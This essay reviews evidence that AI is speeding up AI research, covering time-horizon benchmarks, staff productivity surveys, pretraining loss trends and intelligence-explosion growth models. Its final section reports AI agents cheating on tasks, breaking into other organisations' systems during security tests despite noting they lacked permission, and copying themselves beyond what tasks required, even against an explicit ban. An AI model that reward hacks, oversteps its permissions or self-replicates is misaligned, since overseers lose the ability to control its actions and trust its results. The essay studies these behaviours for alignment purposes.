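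METR has also studied agents inside several companies, with access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes agents doing significant engineering work there. When results were easy to check, as in making a program faster, agents finished projects that would take experts days or weeks. They did much worse when a task required strategic judgment.

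### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR's best-known measure of AI agents is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes on software tasks. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached 1.5 hours. After another year, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, an eightfold increase. The time horizon doubled every four months over that last year, compared with every seven months on the earlier trend. METR then estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model, had a time horizon of 16 hours or more, which was near the limit of what METR could measure with its tasks.

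A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 16 hours, not to how long the model works unattended. An agent may finish such long tasks quickly. Claude took about two hours to trace a fault that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, which Anthropic estimated would have taken a person two to three days. The horizon is measured at a 50% success rate, which is low for work that nobody checks. A project made up of five such tasks would succeed only 3% of the time if the failures were independent. The horizon is shorter at 80% reliability, although Anthropic says the trend looks the same.

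The measure is limited because its tasks have answers that a program can check, unlike much of research. In some apparently successful runs on METR's longest tasks, the agent had cheated. MirrorCode, a benchmark that METR built with the research group Epoch AI, has longer tasks. Agents must recreate a complex program without seeing its source code, and they have completed versions that would take people weeks. But success is still easy to verify, and agents do best on tasks where that is true.

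### Running experiments

Anthropic asks each model it releases to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. The new code must pass the same correctness checks as the old. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

Anthropic warns that the figure of 52 doesn't represent a speedup of real training, because it depends on how inefficient the starting code was. Google's AlphaEvolve shortened Gemini's training by 1%. The rise from 3 to 52 on the same test is better evidence because it shows how much Claude improved at this kind of work. The goal and scoring method were fixed in advance, so the test didn't measure whether Claude would have picked a worthwhile problem.

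Anthropic gave its agents more freedom in a project, published in April 2026, on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each method was scored by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If these were 60% and 80%, a method that reached 70% would close half the gap. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. Claude-based agents, which proposed and tested their own hypotheses and shared their findings, closed 97%.

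The comparison was uneven because the agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing power, while two people working full-time for a week put in roughly 80 hours. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The method that the agents found did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, which is a serious weakness for research meant to guide the training of such models. Even so, the agents designed every experiment themselves rather than carrying out someone else's plan.

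### Choosing what to try

Researchers call the ability to pick worthwhile problems and promising experiments, and to judge which results to trust, "research taste". Anthropic tested one part of it with 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared Claude's suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time in April 2026.

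These results overstate the models' ability, because Anthropic selected moments when the researcher had chosen badly. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If good and bad moments were equally common, a model with rates of 20% and 64% would beat the researcher 42% of the time. Nobody has published the real proportions. The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 64% figure is wide, from about 55% to 72%.

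Claude could still be useful as a second opinion if researchers can tell which of its suggestions to follow. To replace researchers, it would also have to judge which projects are worth doing, and the test covers only the next step within a project. Anthropic reports a large gap between Claude and people in choosing goals, and is unsure whether current training methods can close it. But it says most progress in AI comes from trying things, seeing what breaks and fixing it, rather than from rare new ideas.

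### Judging results

Claude's success rate on Anthropic's most open-ended programming tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. A copy of Claude graded each session as a success or failure, based partly on whether the user had to correct Claude's work. If Claude misses a mistake both when programming and when grading, and the user misses it too, the session counts as a success.

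Anthropic also has Claude review every proposed change to its codebase. The company looked back at past failures of its claude.ai website and found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them before they did any damage. Skilled engineers had missed those bugs. People are still responsible for much of the checking, and human review has become a bottleneck as the amount of code grows.

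At Google DeepMind, agents similarly run some of the experiments for new Gemini models, but the whole cycle still depends on people. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought it conceivable that AI would bring an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, similar to the wave of results it had recently brought in mathematics.

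Companies already depend on agents in their ordinary work for several steps of developing a successor, but people still connect the steps and set the direction. Training a successor therefore remains at the first level of the maturity scale (separate steps).

### How much faster do people work?

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have done anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had criticized Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey, citing the survey's sample size, its wording, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

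METR knew of that difficulty from its own controlled trial in 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks in their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The trial used models from early 2025, so it is out of date as a measure of AI's usefulness, but it is still a good reason to doubt people's estimates of their own speed.

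In February 2026, METR (2026) reported that newer models speed developers up, but its follow-up trial could no longer reliably measure by how much. Some developers avoided the trial or held back tasks because they did not want to work without AI. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off others. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most, and METR considers its estimate of the speedup probably a lower bound.

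A trial of this kind measures how long a task takes, while Anthropic polled people about how much they produce. A METR survey (2026) separates "speed" from "value", which is how much the worker's team or managers would care about the result. The two can differ because AI changes which tasks people do. If AI makes drawing charts ten times faster and a researcher responds by drawing ten times as many, the research may hardly benefit.

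The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's eightfold rise in code. If a researcher's results grow with the cube root of the amount of useful code, eight times as much useful code would double the results. Thomas Kwa of METR used a different economic model to argue from the same rise that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive, unless the code is much less valuable than it used to be.

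### From faster researchers to faster progress

Even a large gain for researchers speeds up progress by a smaller amount. Ajeya Cotra explains why in two steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic.

Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find methods that get more out of the same computing power. AI assistance mainly speeds up the search for better methods. If computing power and methods contributed equally to past progress, and computing power keeps growing at the same rate, better methods would have to arrive three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. If methods contributed two-thirds, they would have to arrive 2.5 times as fast.

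Second, finding methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labor, so tripling the rate takes nine times the labor. If contributions are equal at both steps and labor speeds up by a factor of L, overall progress speeds up by a factor of (1 + √L)/2.

| Speedup in researchers' labor | Speedup in finding better methods | Speedup in overall progress |
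|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times (median in Anthropic's March 2026 poll) | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times (informal reports from Anthropic staff in late 2026) | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

The formula is a simplification. Cotra adds that new methods become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so AI has to help more and more to keep progress at the new pace. She guesses that a doubling now requires about ten times the labor, but calls that figure very uncertain. Her estimate is close to what Anthropic's staff report, but their reports have the same weakness as the poll. A 10-fold speedup here means that each researcher does ten days' work in a day, which is more than having ten assistants, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done.

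### METR's measurement at Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on models, computing power, staffing and AI use. Their main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number.

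METR estimates that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, which METR says may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. All these estimates are based on well-specified tasks, so they may not apply to messier work.

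Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimated speedup was about 1.7 times before Anthropic's latest unreleased models and 1.9 times with them. Many outsiders had expected less. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company's private report gave a central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators.

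dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the data and found that they also fit well with a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR argues against a jump alone, but a jump combined with a smaller acceleration would make the lasting change smaller than a doubling. With so few models, it is hard to distinguish this pattern from a lasting doubling by fitting a trend line.

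### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI offers a different kind of evidence. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text one token at a time. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. The loss is the average of −ln pᵢ over all the tokens in that text, where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0.

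In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code, and proposed that companies use this measure to set shared limits on development. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a recent model that produced groundbreaking mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave to the correct next token, e^(−loss), rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

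In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining loss figures, leaving out an internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. This is striking because, under standard scaling laws, each doubling of computing power reduces loss by less than the one before.

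The sevenfold figure depends heavily on how little the loss fell in the earlier period. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5's loss by about 0.08 within roughly a year, half the recent pace. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss then hardly moved for almost three years. GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, although it was far more capable. OpenAI made most of its progress in those years in later stages of training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from what succeeds.

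The measurement may also exaggerate the contrast. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the published losses could hide progress made in 2024 if they are not adjusted for the change. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tested on a small amount of text. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the drop.

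A sevenfold change in loss also does not mean that capabilities improve seven times as fast. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Anthropic's chief science officer makes the same point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which also publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, writing that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates that among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, capabilities still rose about half as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). This figure may be different for leading closed models.

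### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

Loss can fall faster because a company uses more computing power, because its researchers have better ideas or because AI helps them. OpenAI's record does not separate these causes. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the first two may be enough. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of human research together and then caught up by using computing power it had been unable to use before. gw does not claim to have proved this, but considers it the default explanation until someone offers a better one.

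The timing supports gw's explanation for the start of the drop. A model released in early 2026 drew on research from 2025, when agents were less capable, and outside estimates put the largest training runs alone at three to four months. AI assistance could have contributed more to OpenAI's later models. If the catch-up explanation is right, the fall in loss should also slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog.

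METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace is now twice the old one, that guess implies it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. If the pace is only 1.4 times the old one, it would be about 1.1 times without AI. METR calls its judgment substantially uncertain, and Anthropic removed the reasons for it from the public version. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the company redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check the benchmark trend but not the attribution to AI.

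A rival explanation is that Anthropic was late to get the full benefit of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that capabilities accelerated on three of four measures around the time that reasoning models appeared in 2024. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, responding to METR's assessment, observes that this earlier acceleration was mostly OpenAI's. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, before agents could help much with research, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Since each company sped up once and by a similar amount, they might have done so for the same reason.

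This fits METR's view that other causes were important in late 2025 but conflicts with its view of what sustains the pace now. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks both explanations are partly right: AI added a lot of research labor, and reinforcement learning also made progress easier. More benchmark results may not show how much each contributed. If Anthropic's progress keeps getting faster, a one-time gain from reinforcement learning will become a less likely explanation. A steady pace would fit either explanation, because AI could be helping more each month while new methods become harder to find.

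## Would faster AI research keep speeding itself up?

METR estimates that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before. AI assistance may have raised the pace once, to a new steady level, or each improvement in AI may speed up the research behind the next one, so that the pace keeps rising. Economists study this question with a standard model of how new ideas build on old ones. Most estimates of the model's key ratio lie near or somewhat above the value at which progress would keep accelerating. But these estimates are very uncertain and come from years when computing power was also growing fast.

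### The growth model

The economist Charles Jones proposed the model in 1995. Applied to AI, it has two main quantities: the level of AI software, A, and research effort, R. A stands for how much work the software gets out of a given amount of computing power. It grows at the rate

g = k × R^a × A^(−b)

where k is a constant. The exponent a is the return to effort. If a = 1, twice as many researchers make software improve twice as fast, and a lower value means that they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how much harder new ideas get as software improves. If b = 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate unless research effort rises.

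Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A, and g varies as A^(a − b). Growth accelerates if a is larger than b and slows if a is smaller. Researchers usually report the ratio r = a/b, which makes the threshold r = 1.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought illustrate the two outcomes in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their example, one AI researcher writes a paper a month, and after two months and two papers the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, so progress slows. If it takes three papers, they need a month and a half, so progress speeds up. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second the number of researchers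 grows faster than the number of papers needed for each doubling.

The table shows how far small differences in a can carry, with b = 1 and a first doubling that takes six months.

| | a = 0.8 | a = 1 | a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the one before | 15% longer | The same | 13% shorter |
| Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | 121 months | 60 months | 35 months |
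| Length of the eleventh doubling | 24 months | 6 months | 1.5 months |
| Long run | Growth keeps slowing | Steady growth | Runaway growth within about 46 months |

The 46 months are the sum of ever shorter doubling times, 6 + 5.2 + 4.5 + … = 6/(1 − 0.87). Mathematically, infinitely many doublings fit into that time. Real software would reach physical limits first, though nobody knows how far away those limits are, and r would have to fall below 1 as the software approached them.

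Progress can also be fast for a while when r is below 1. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software improves about 30-fold in under a year. If r were 3 and the first doubling also took a month, the fifth would take about five days.

The slowdown at a = 0.8 also depends on hardware staying fixed. If the computing power available to AI researchers keeps growing, then under the same formula the growth rate of software settles at four times that of computing power. If hardware doubled every year, software would eventually double every three months.

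The ratio r determines whether growth accelerates, and the difference a − b determines how quickly. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, average earlier estimates to get a = 1.40 and b = 1.01. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, they calculate that progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. If both exponents were half as large, r would be the same, but reaching that speed would take about 32 months. The smaller values may be more realistic, since many versions of the model don't allow a to exceed 1.

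### What the estimates of r are based on

Researchers estimate r from past years, when people did the research. If software improves and research effort grows at steady rates, r is the first rate divided by the second. In a Forethought report, for example, Eth and Davidson compare a median efficiency gain of 28% a year for algorithms in general with growth of about 7% a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates. That gives an r of about 4, which they treat with great caution.

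The best data come from computer chess. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the records of Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers measure how much each update improves its play. Epoch AI converted those gains into equivalent computing time and compared them with the number of tests the developers had run. This gave an r of 0.83, slightly below the threshold. For each of the other fields, Epoch AI had only an average rate of progress and a count of the people publishing on the subject.

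Ho and Whitfill later made similar estimates for language models and computer vision. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, relied mainly on the rate of decline in the computing power needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance. After pooling this with three estimates for training, Tadepalli estimated that efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year while research staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold. The two rates are nearly equal, so r is 1.07.

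| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Epoch AI, as reported by Forethought | Linear programming | 1.1 | Not significantly above 1 |
| Epoch AI, as reported by Forethought | Learning to play games from little data | 1.6 | Not significantly above 1 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
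| Forethought | Judgment based on several fields | None given | 1–4, or 0.5–2 with fixed hardware |
| Tadepalli | Leading AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Apart from Forethought's broader judgment, only the estimate for language models has a range entirely above 1. For comparison, Epoch AI cites an estimate of 0.32 for the whole US economy. Software research seems to yield higher returns than most research, which makes runaway growth more plausible in software than in other fields.

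Chan and colleagues describe several ways in which the estimates could be wrong. Most measure the computing power needed to train a model, but the size of an AI workforce depends on the computing power needed to run a model. The number of published authors is a poor measure of research effort, especially when companies keep much of their research secret. The estimates may be too low because they mostly leave out later stages of training and improvements to the harness. They may be too high because some advances, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, bring large gains at high computing power but fairly small ones at low computing power. Researchers on fixed hardware could not count on such advances.

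### Work that AI cannot speed up

The formula assumes AI does all the research. If people still have to do some of it, their share limits the total gain. Suppose AI cannot speed up 10% of the work and makes the other 90% s times as fast. The whole job then goes 1/(0.1 + 0.9/s) times as fast. The speedup is 5.3 times for s = 10 and 9.2 times for s = 100, and it stays below 10 times however large s gets. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic cites its own code-review bottleneck as an example.

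Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If AI did that 26% instantly and the remaining work took as long as before, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. AI also speeds up the remaining work, so the actual limit is higher.

The main reply is that the human share of the work keeps shrinking, and at 1% the limit on the speedup would be 100 times. Tadepalli estimates how fast that share could shrink by sorting tasks by how long they take a person and assuming that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon. Given the mix of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling of the horizon would automate about 60% of the work still left to people. Two doublings would cut a 10% share to 4% and then to 1.6%, raising the limit to 25 times and then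 to about 60. But Tadepalli attributes only 46% of the horizon's recent growth to better software, so on fixed hardware a doubling would take about nine months instead of four.

This argument is weakest in assuming that long tasks are the hard ones. Claude is still weak at choosing research goals, though a person can choose one in five minutes. A longer time horizon may do little to automate that part of the job.

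The limit of ten also assumes that more automated work cannot make up for a shortage of human work. Sometimes it can, as when a researcher with poor judgment tries a hundred ideas instead of one. With the degree of substitution in Tadepalli's main calculation, the limit on the gain would be about 370 times if people did 10% of the tasks, although getting close to that would require enormous computing power.

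Tadepalli concludes that runaway growth on fixed hardware requires AI to take over research tasks fast enough that people don't become the bottleneck. The cost of running AI must also fall fast enough to supply workers for those tasks, or a fixed number of AI systems will have to cover more and more of them. In 200,000 simulations that drew each input from its plausible range, both conditions held 49% of the time. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges reflect scattered historical data. The cost condition was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, which suggests that it is the likelier obstacle. But the model covers only AI thinking replacing human thinking and leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

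### Experiments need computing power

AI researchers test most ideas by training models, which takes processors as well as thought. If the number of processors stays fixed, a growing AI workforce will spend more of its time waiting for them. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily thinking can replace experiments, with 0 meaning it can't replace them at all. The table assumes that thinking and computing power start out equally important and that only thinking increases.

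| Elasticity of substitution | Research output with 10 times the thinking | With 100 times | With 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | 266 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | Just under 2 times | Just under 2 times |
| 0 | No gain | No gain | No gain |

At any elasticity below 1, there is a ceiling on how much more thinking can help, and at 0.5 the first tenfold increase gets most of the way to it. Evidence on the true elasticity is contradictory. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two models to limited data on research computing and wages. In the first, thinking was a good substitute for computing power. In the second, which accounted for experiments having to grow with the leading models, the elasticity was near 0.

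The two models differ in how much they assume researchers can learn from small experiments. If experiments of a fixed size are good enough, more efficient software lets the same processors run more of them each year. Efficiency doesn't have this effect if experiments have to be nearly as large as the newest AI model, because companies use the savings to train larger models and the experiments have to grow with them.

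A middle assumption can also put r below the threshold. One calculation in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives computing power two-thirds of the weight in research and labor one-third. Counting the growth of both, r is about 1. But on fixed hardware AI adds only labor, so r falls to a third of that, or about 0.3. Ho and Whitfill got a much higher r for language models, 1.89, when they credited all the progress to researchers.

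Eth and Davidson lowered their estimate from 1–4 to 0.5–2 to allow for fixed hardware, but they think AI researchers could work around much of this limit. AI researchers could find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and spend longer choosing the next one. They could also shift to work that needs little computing power, such as improving harnesses. They could predict the behavior of large models from small ones, as OpenAI did when it forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

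Forecasting how well a known method will perform is easier than finding out whether a new one will work at full size. For instance, the supervision method that Anthropic's agents found did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. This is only one case, but failures like it would force researchers to run large experiments.

No company has yet tested whether AI research would keep speeding itself up on a fixed amount of hardware, because all of them keep adding processors. Anthropic's recent acceleration therefore can't show what would happen if its computing power stopped growing.

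### Each round takes time

The growth model treats progress as continuous, but AI systems improve in steps because a company has to train a new model before that model can help with the next one. A leading training run can take three months or more. In the a = 1.2 example, the doubling time falls to three months after about 23 months. From then on, software would have to double in less time than such a run can take.

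Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that if each round of AI research has a minimum length, growth cannot become infinite at a set date, however large the gain per round, because only a finite number of rounds fit into any period. Growth can become infinite by a set date only if the rounds shrink toward zero fast enough for their total length to stay finite. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on would all fit within two years, but rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on would take forever, because their total length grows without limit.

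Training could take less than three months. Forethought gives the example of a 30-fold gain in training efficiency, which a company could split between a run that takes a third of the time and a model trained with ten times as much effective computing power. The company could also keep improving a finished model instead of starting again. Ord doubts that such measures could shorten the rounds indefinitely. An agent can revise its harness in seconds, but the harness is only a small part of what makes a system good at research, and the gains run out if nothing else changes. In the experiments with self-editing agents, for example, scores leveled off while the model stayed fixed.

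Progress could still be very fast if each round of improvement had a minimum length. If every round took three months and doubled the level of software, that level would rise 16-fold a year. Ord considers it plausible that growth would speed up as machines replaced people, hold at a high, steady rate once rounds could get no shorter, and finally level off. Society would have little time to react during the middle stage, even though growth never became infinitely fast.

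### Would the growth be in intelligence?

All these calculations measure how efficiently software does research, and Ord points out that efficiency could explode without intelligence doing the same. Running more copies of a mediocre researcher may never produce the ideas of an exceptional one. If so, the models overstate what cheaper AI labor achieves. But the models also leave out the extra value of a system that has better ideas, so the error could go either way.

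Whether progress looks steady or exponential can depend on the measure. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the standard rating of playing strength, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. An infinite time horizon on METR's tests would mean that a model never failed at the kind of task tested, but it could still learn more slowly than a person or be less creative.

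According to Ord, the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the ability to learn many new skills efficiently. By that definition, a rising benchmark score doesn't by itself show that a system has become more intelligent. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) lists Chollet among the critics who expect diminishing returns or more fundamental constraints to keep AI from rapidly advancing beyond what people can understand or control.

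Training data could be one such constraint. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can instead practice on problems whose answers a computer can check. Feedback in biology is slower and more expensive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes narrow capabilities, such as optimizing AI code, from broad ones that are useful throughout the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without broad ones keeping up. That would be less dramatic than Good's intelligence explosion, though a system superhuman only at programming and hacking could still be hard to control.

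### How the sceptics' case fares against the evidence from 2026

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers out of 182 people invited. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at leading companies, who know more about their own systems but also have a stake in them. Because so few of those invited took part, and the interviews took place before most of the recent acceleration, the results are weak evidence of what researchers in the field think now.

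Some sceptics predict that AI progress will follow an S-curve, rising steeply and then flattening. Anthropic accepts that this could happen if researchers lack a necessary idea or run short of chips and electricity, but it considers this unlikely and says that none of the capabilities it measures has begun to level off. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic also counts against an early plateau. It is weaker evidence against diminishing returns, because a company can offset them for years by adding staff and chips.

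The evidence better supports the sceptics on how strong the feedback is now. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress could sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. This is a rough estimate based on how much AI companies say the technology helps their engineers, and such reports can be badly wrong. But Cunningham and colleagues also find that the effect has been getting stronger, so the gap to 15% may be closing.

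In a July note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors looked at reasons an acceleration might die out, including shortages of data and computing power. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't show that it is likely.

A few more years of rising benchmark scores might not settle the question. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) cautions that AI systems can improve over a few generations, and even get better at making improvements, without causing lasting acceleration. More direct evidence would have to come from inside the AI companies. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the simulated explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs together. Ho and Whitfill propose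 randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and comparing what they discover, which would measure how far good thinking can make up for limited computing power.

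## Do AI systems act against their instructions, and would they replicate unasked?

AI systems do act against their instructions, mostly to finish a task or score well on it. In 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into other organizations' computers during security tests, and the reasoning of some models included statements that they had no permission. The evidence on replication is weaker. In a 2025 study, agents copied themselves without being told to, but copying was a normal way to do the job, so the study doesn't show that a system would copy itself to survive.

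### Four explanations for a broken rule

An agent that does something forbidden may have misread its instructions, or the instructions may have been unclear. In one test by the UK AI Security Institute, the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and some they could not. The agents also had live internet access, but no instructions on how they could use it. GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions, and according to OpenAI, the institute considers the missing instructions a possible cause.

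The agent may instead be reward hacking, which means cheating the measure of success. Or it may be knowingly exceeding its permissions to finish the task, which METR calls "overreach". Finally, it may be pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its user set, such as staying in operation.

An agent may start a second copy of itself because it thinks it is allowed to, expects a better score, needs help with the work or wants to survive. Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by changing one condition and running the agent again.

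| Explanation | What to change | What the agent should then do |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction | State the limit plainly | Stop |
| Reward hacking | Make the cheat useless for the score, and tell the agent | Stop |
| Overstepping to finish the task | Let the agent give up without penalty | Stop |
| A goal of its own | Make all three changes | Continue |

The explanations can overlap, since an agent may overstep its permission to cheat. The agent's written reasoning also helps, but it is weaker evidence than a rerun because models don't always write down what drives their choices.

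### Copies nobody asked for

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, gave agents a job in two scenarios, using prompts that didn't mention copying, and recorded whether the agents copied themselves. Each agent was a service on a cluster, a group of computers where operators routinely start extra copies of a program when demand rises. In the first scenario, requests piled up and the researchers prompted the agent to take "appropriate measures" to restore normal service. In the second, an automatic process was removing copies of the service to free up resources, and the agent had to keep the service available.

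The researchers tested 18 models, three of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 21 setups. They ran each setup ten times per scenario. Agents made at least one copy in 157 of the 210 runs in the first scenario and 131 of 210 in the second. The agents made more copies than the job required in about a third of runs in each scenario (71 in the first and 67 in the second).

Zhang and colleagues conclude that over half of the agents showed a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication. This is true if we count every setup that exceeded the requirement at least once, which 14 of 21 did in the first scenario and 11 did in the second. Several of these exceeded it in only one or two of their ten runs.

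The copying looks more like overzealous work than self-preservation. The first task required an agent to scale the service to at least three copies, so an agent that refused to copy itself would have failed. The agents could do this with an ordinary administrator's command, and the copies stayed on the same cluster. For closed models, a copy contained only the harness, not the model itself.

A variation on the first scenario tested the survival explanation more directly. In the original version, four models made copies in 39 of 40 runs. When the prompt forbade them to consume or interfere with the cluster's resources, they still made copies in 21 of 40. According to the published figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped completely, while Claude Sonnet 4 made copies in all ten of its runs, but the accompanying text says that the Claude models complied. These 21 runs are the study's best evidence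 of agents acting against an instruction, although the ban conflicted with the job and left no obvious way to do it.

The researchers then kept the ban and added a warning that an agent that failed would be shut down and replaced. If the agents were copying themselves to survive, this should have led to many more copies, but the number of runs with copies rose only from 21 to 22. The extra run came from OpenAI's o4-mini. Zhang and colleagues treat it as a sign that survival pressure can bring the risk back, but one run in ten could easily be chance. The test was also limited because two of the four models were already copying themselves in nearly every run, so their totals could barely rise.

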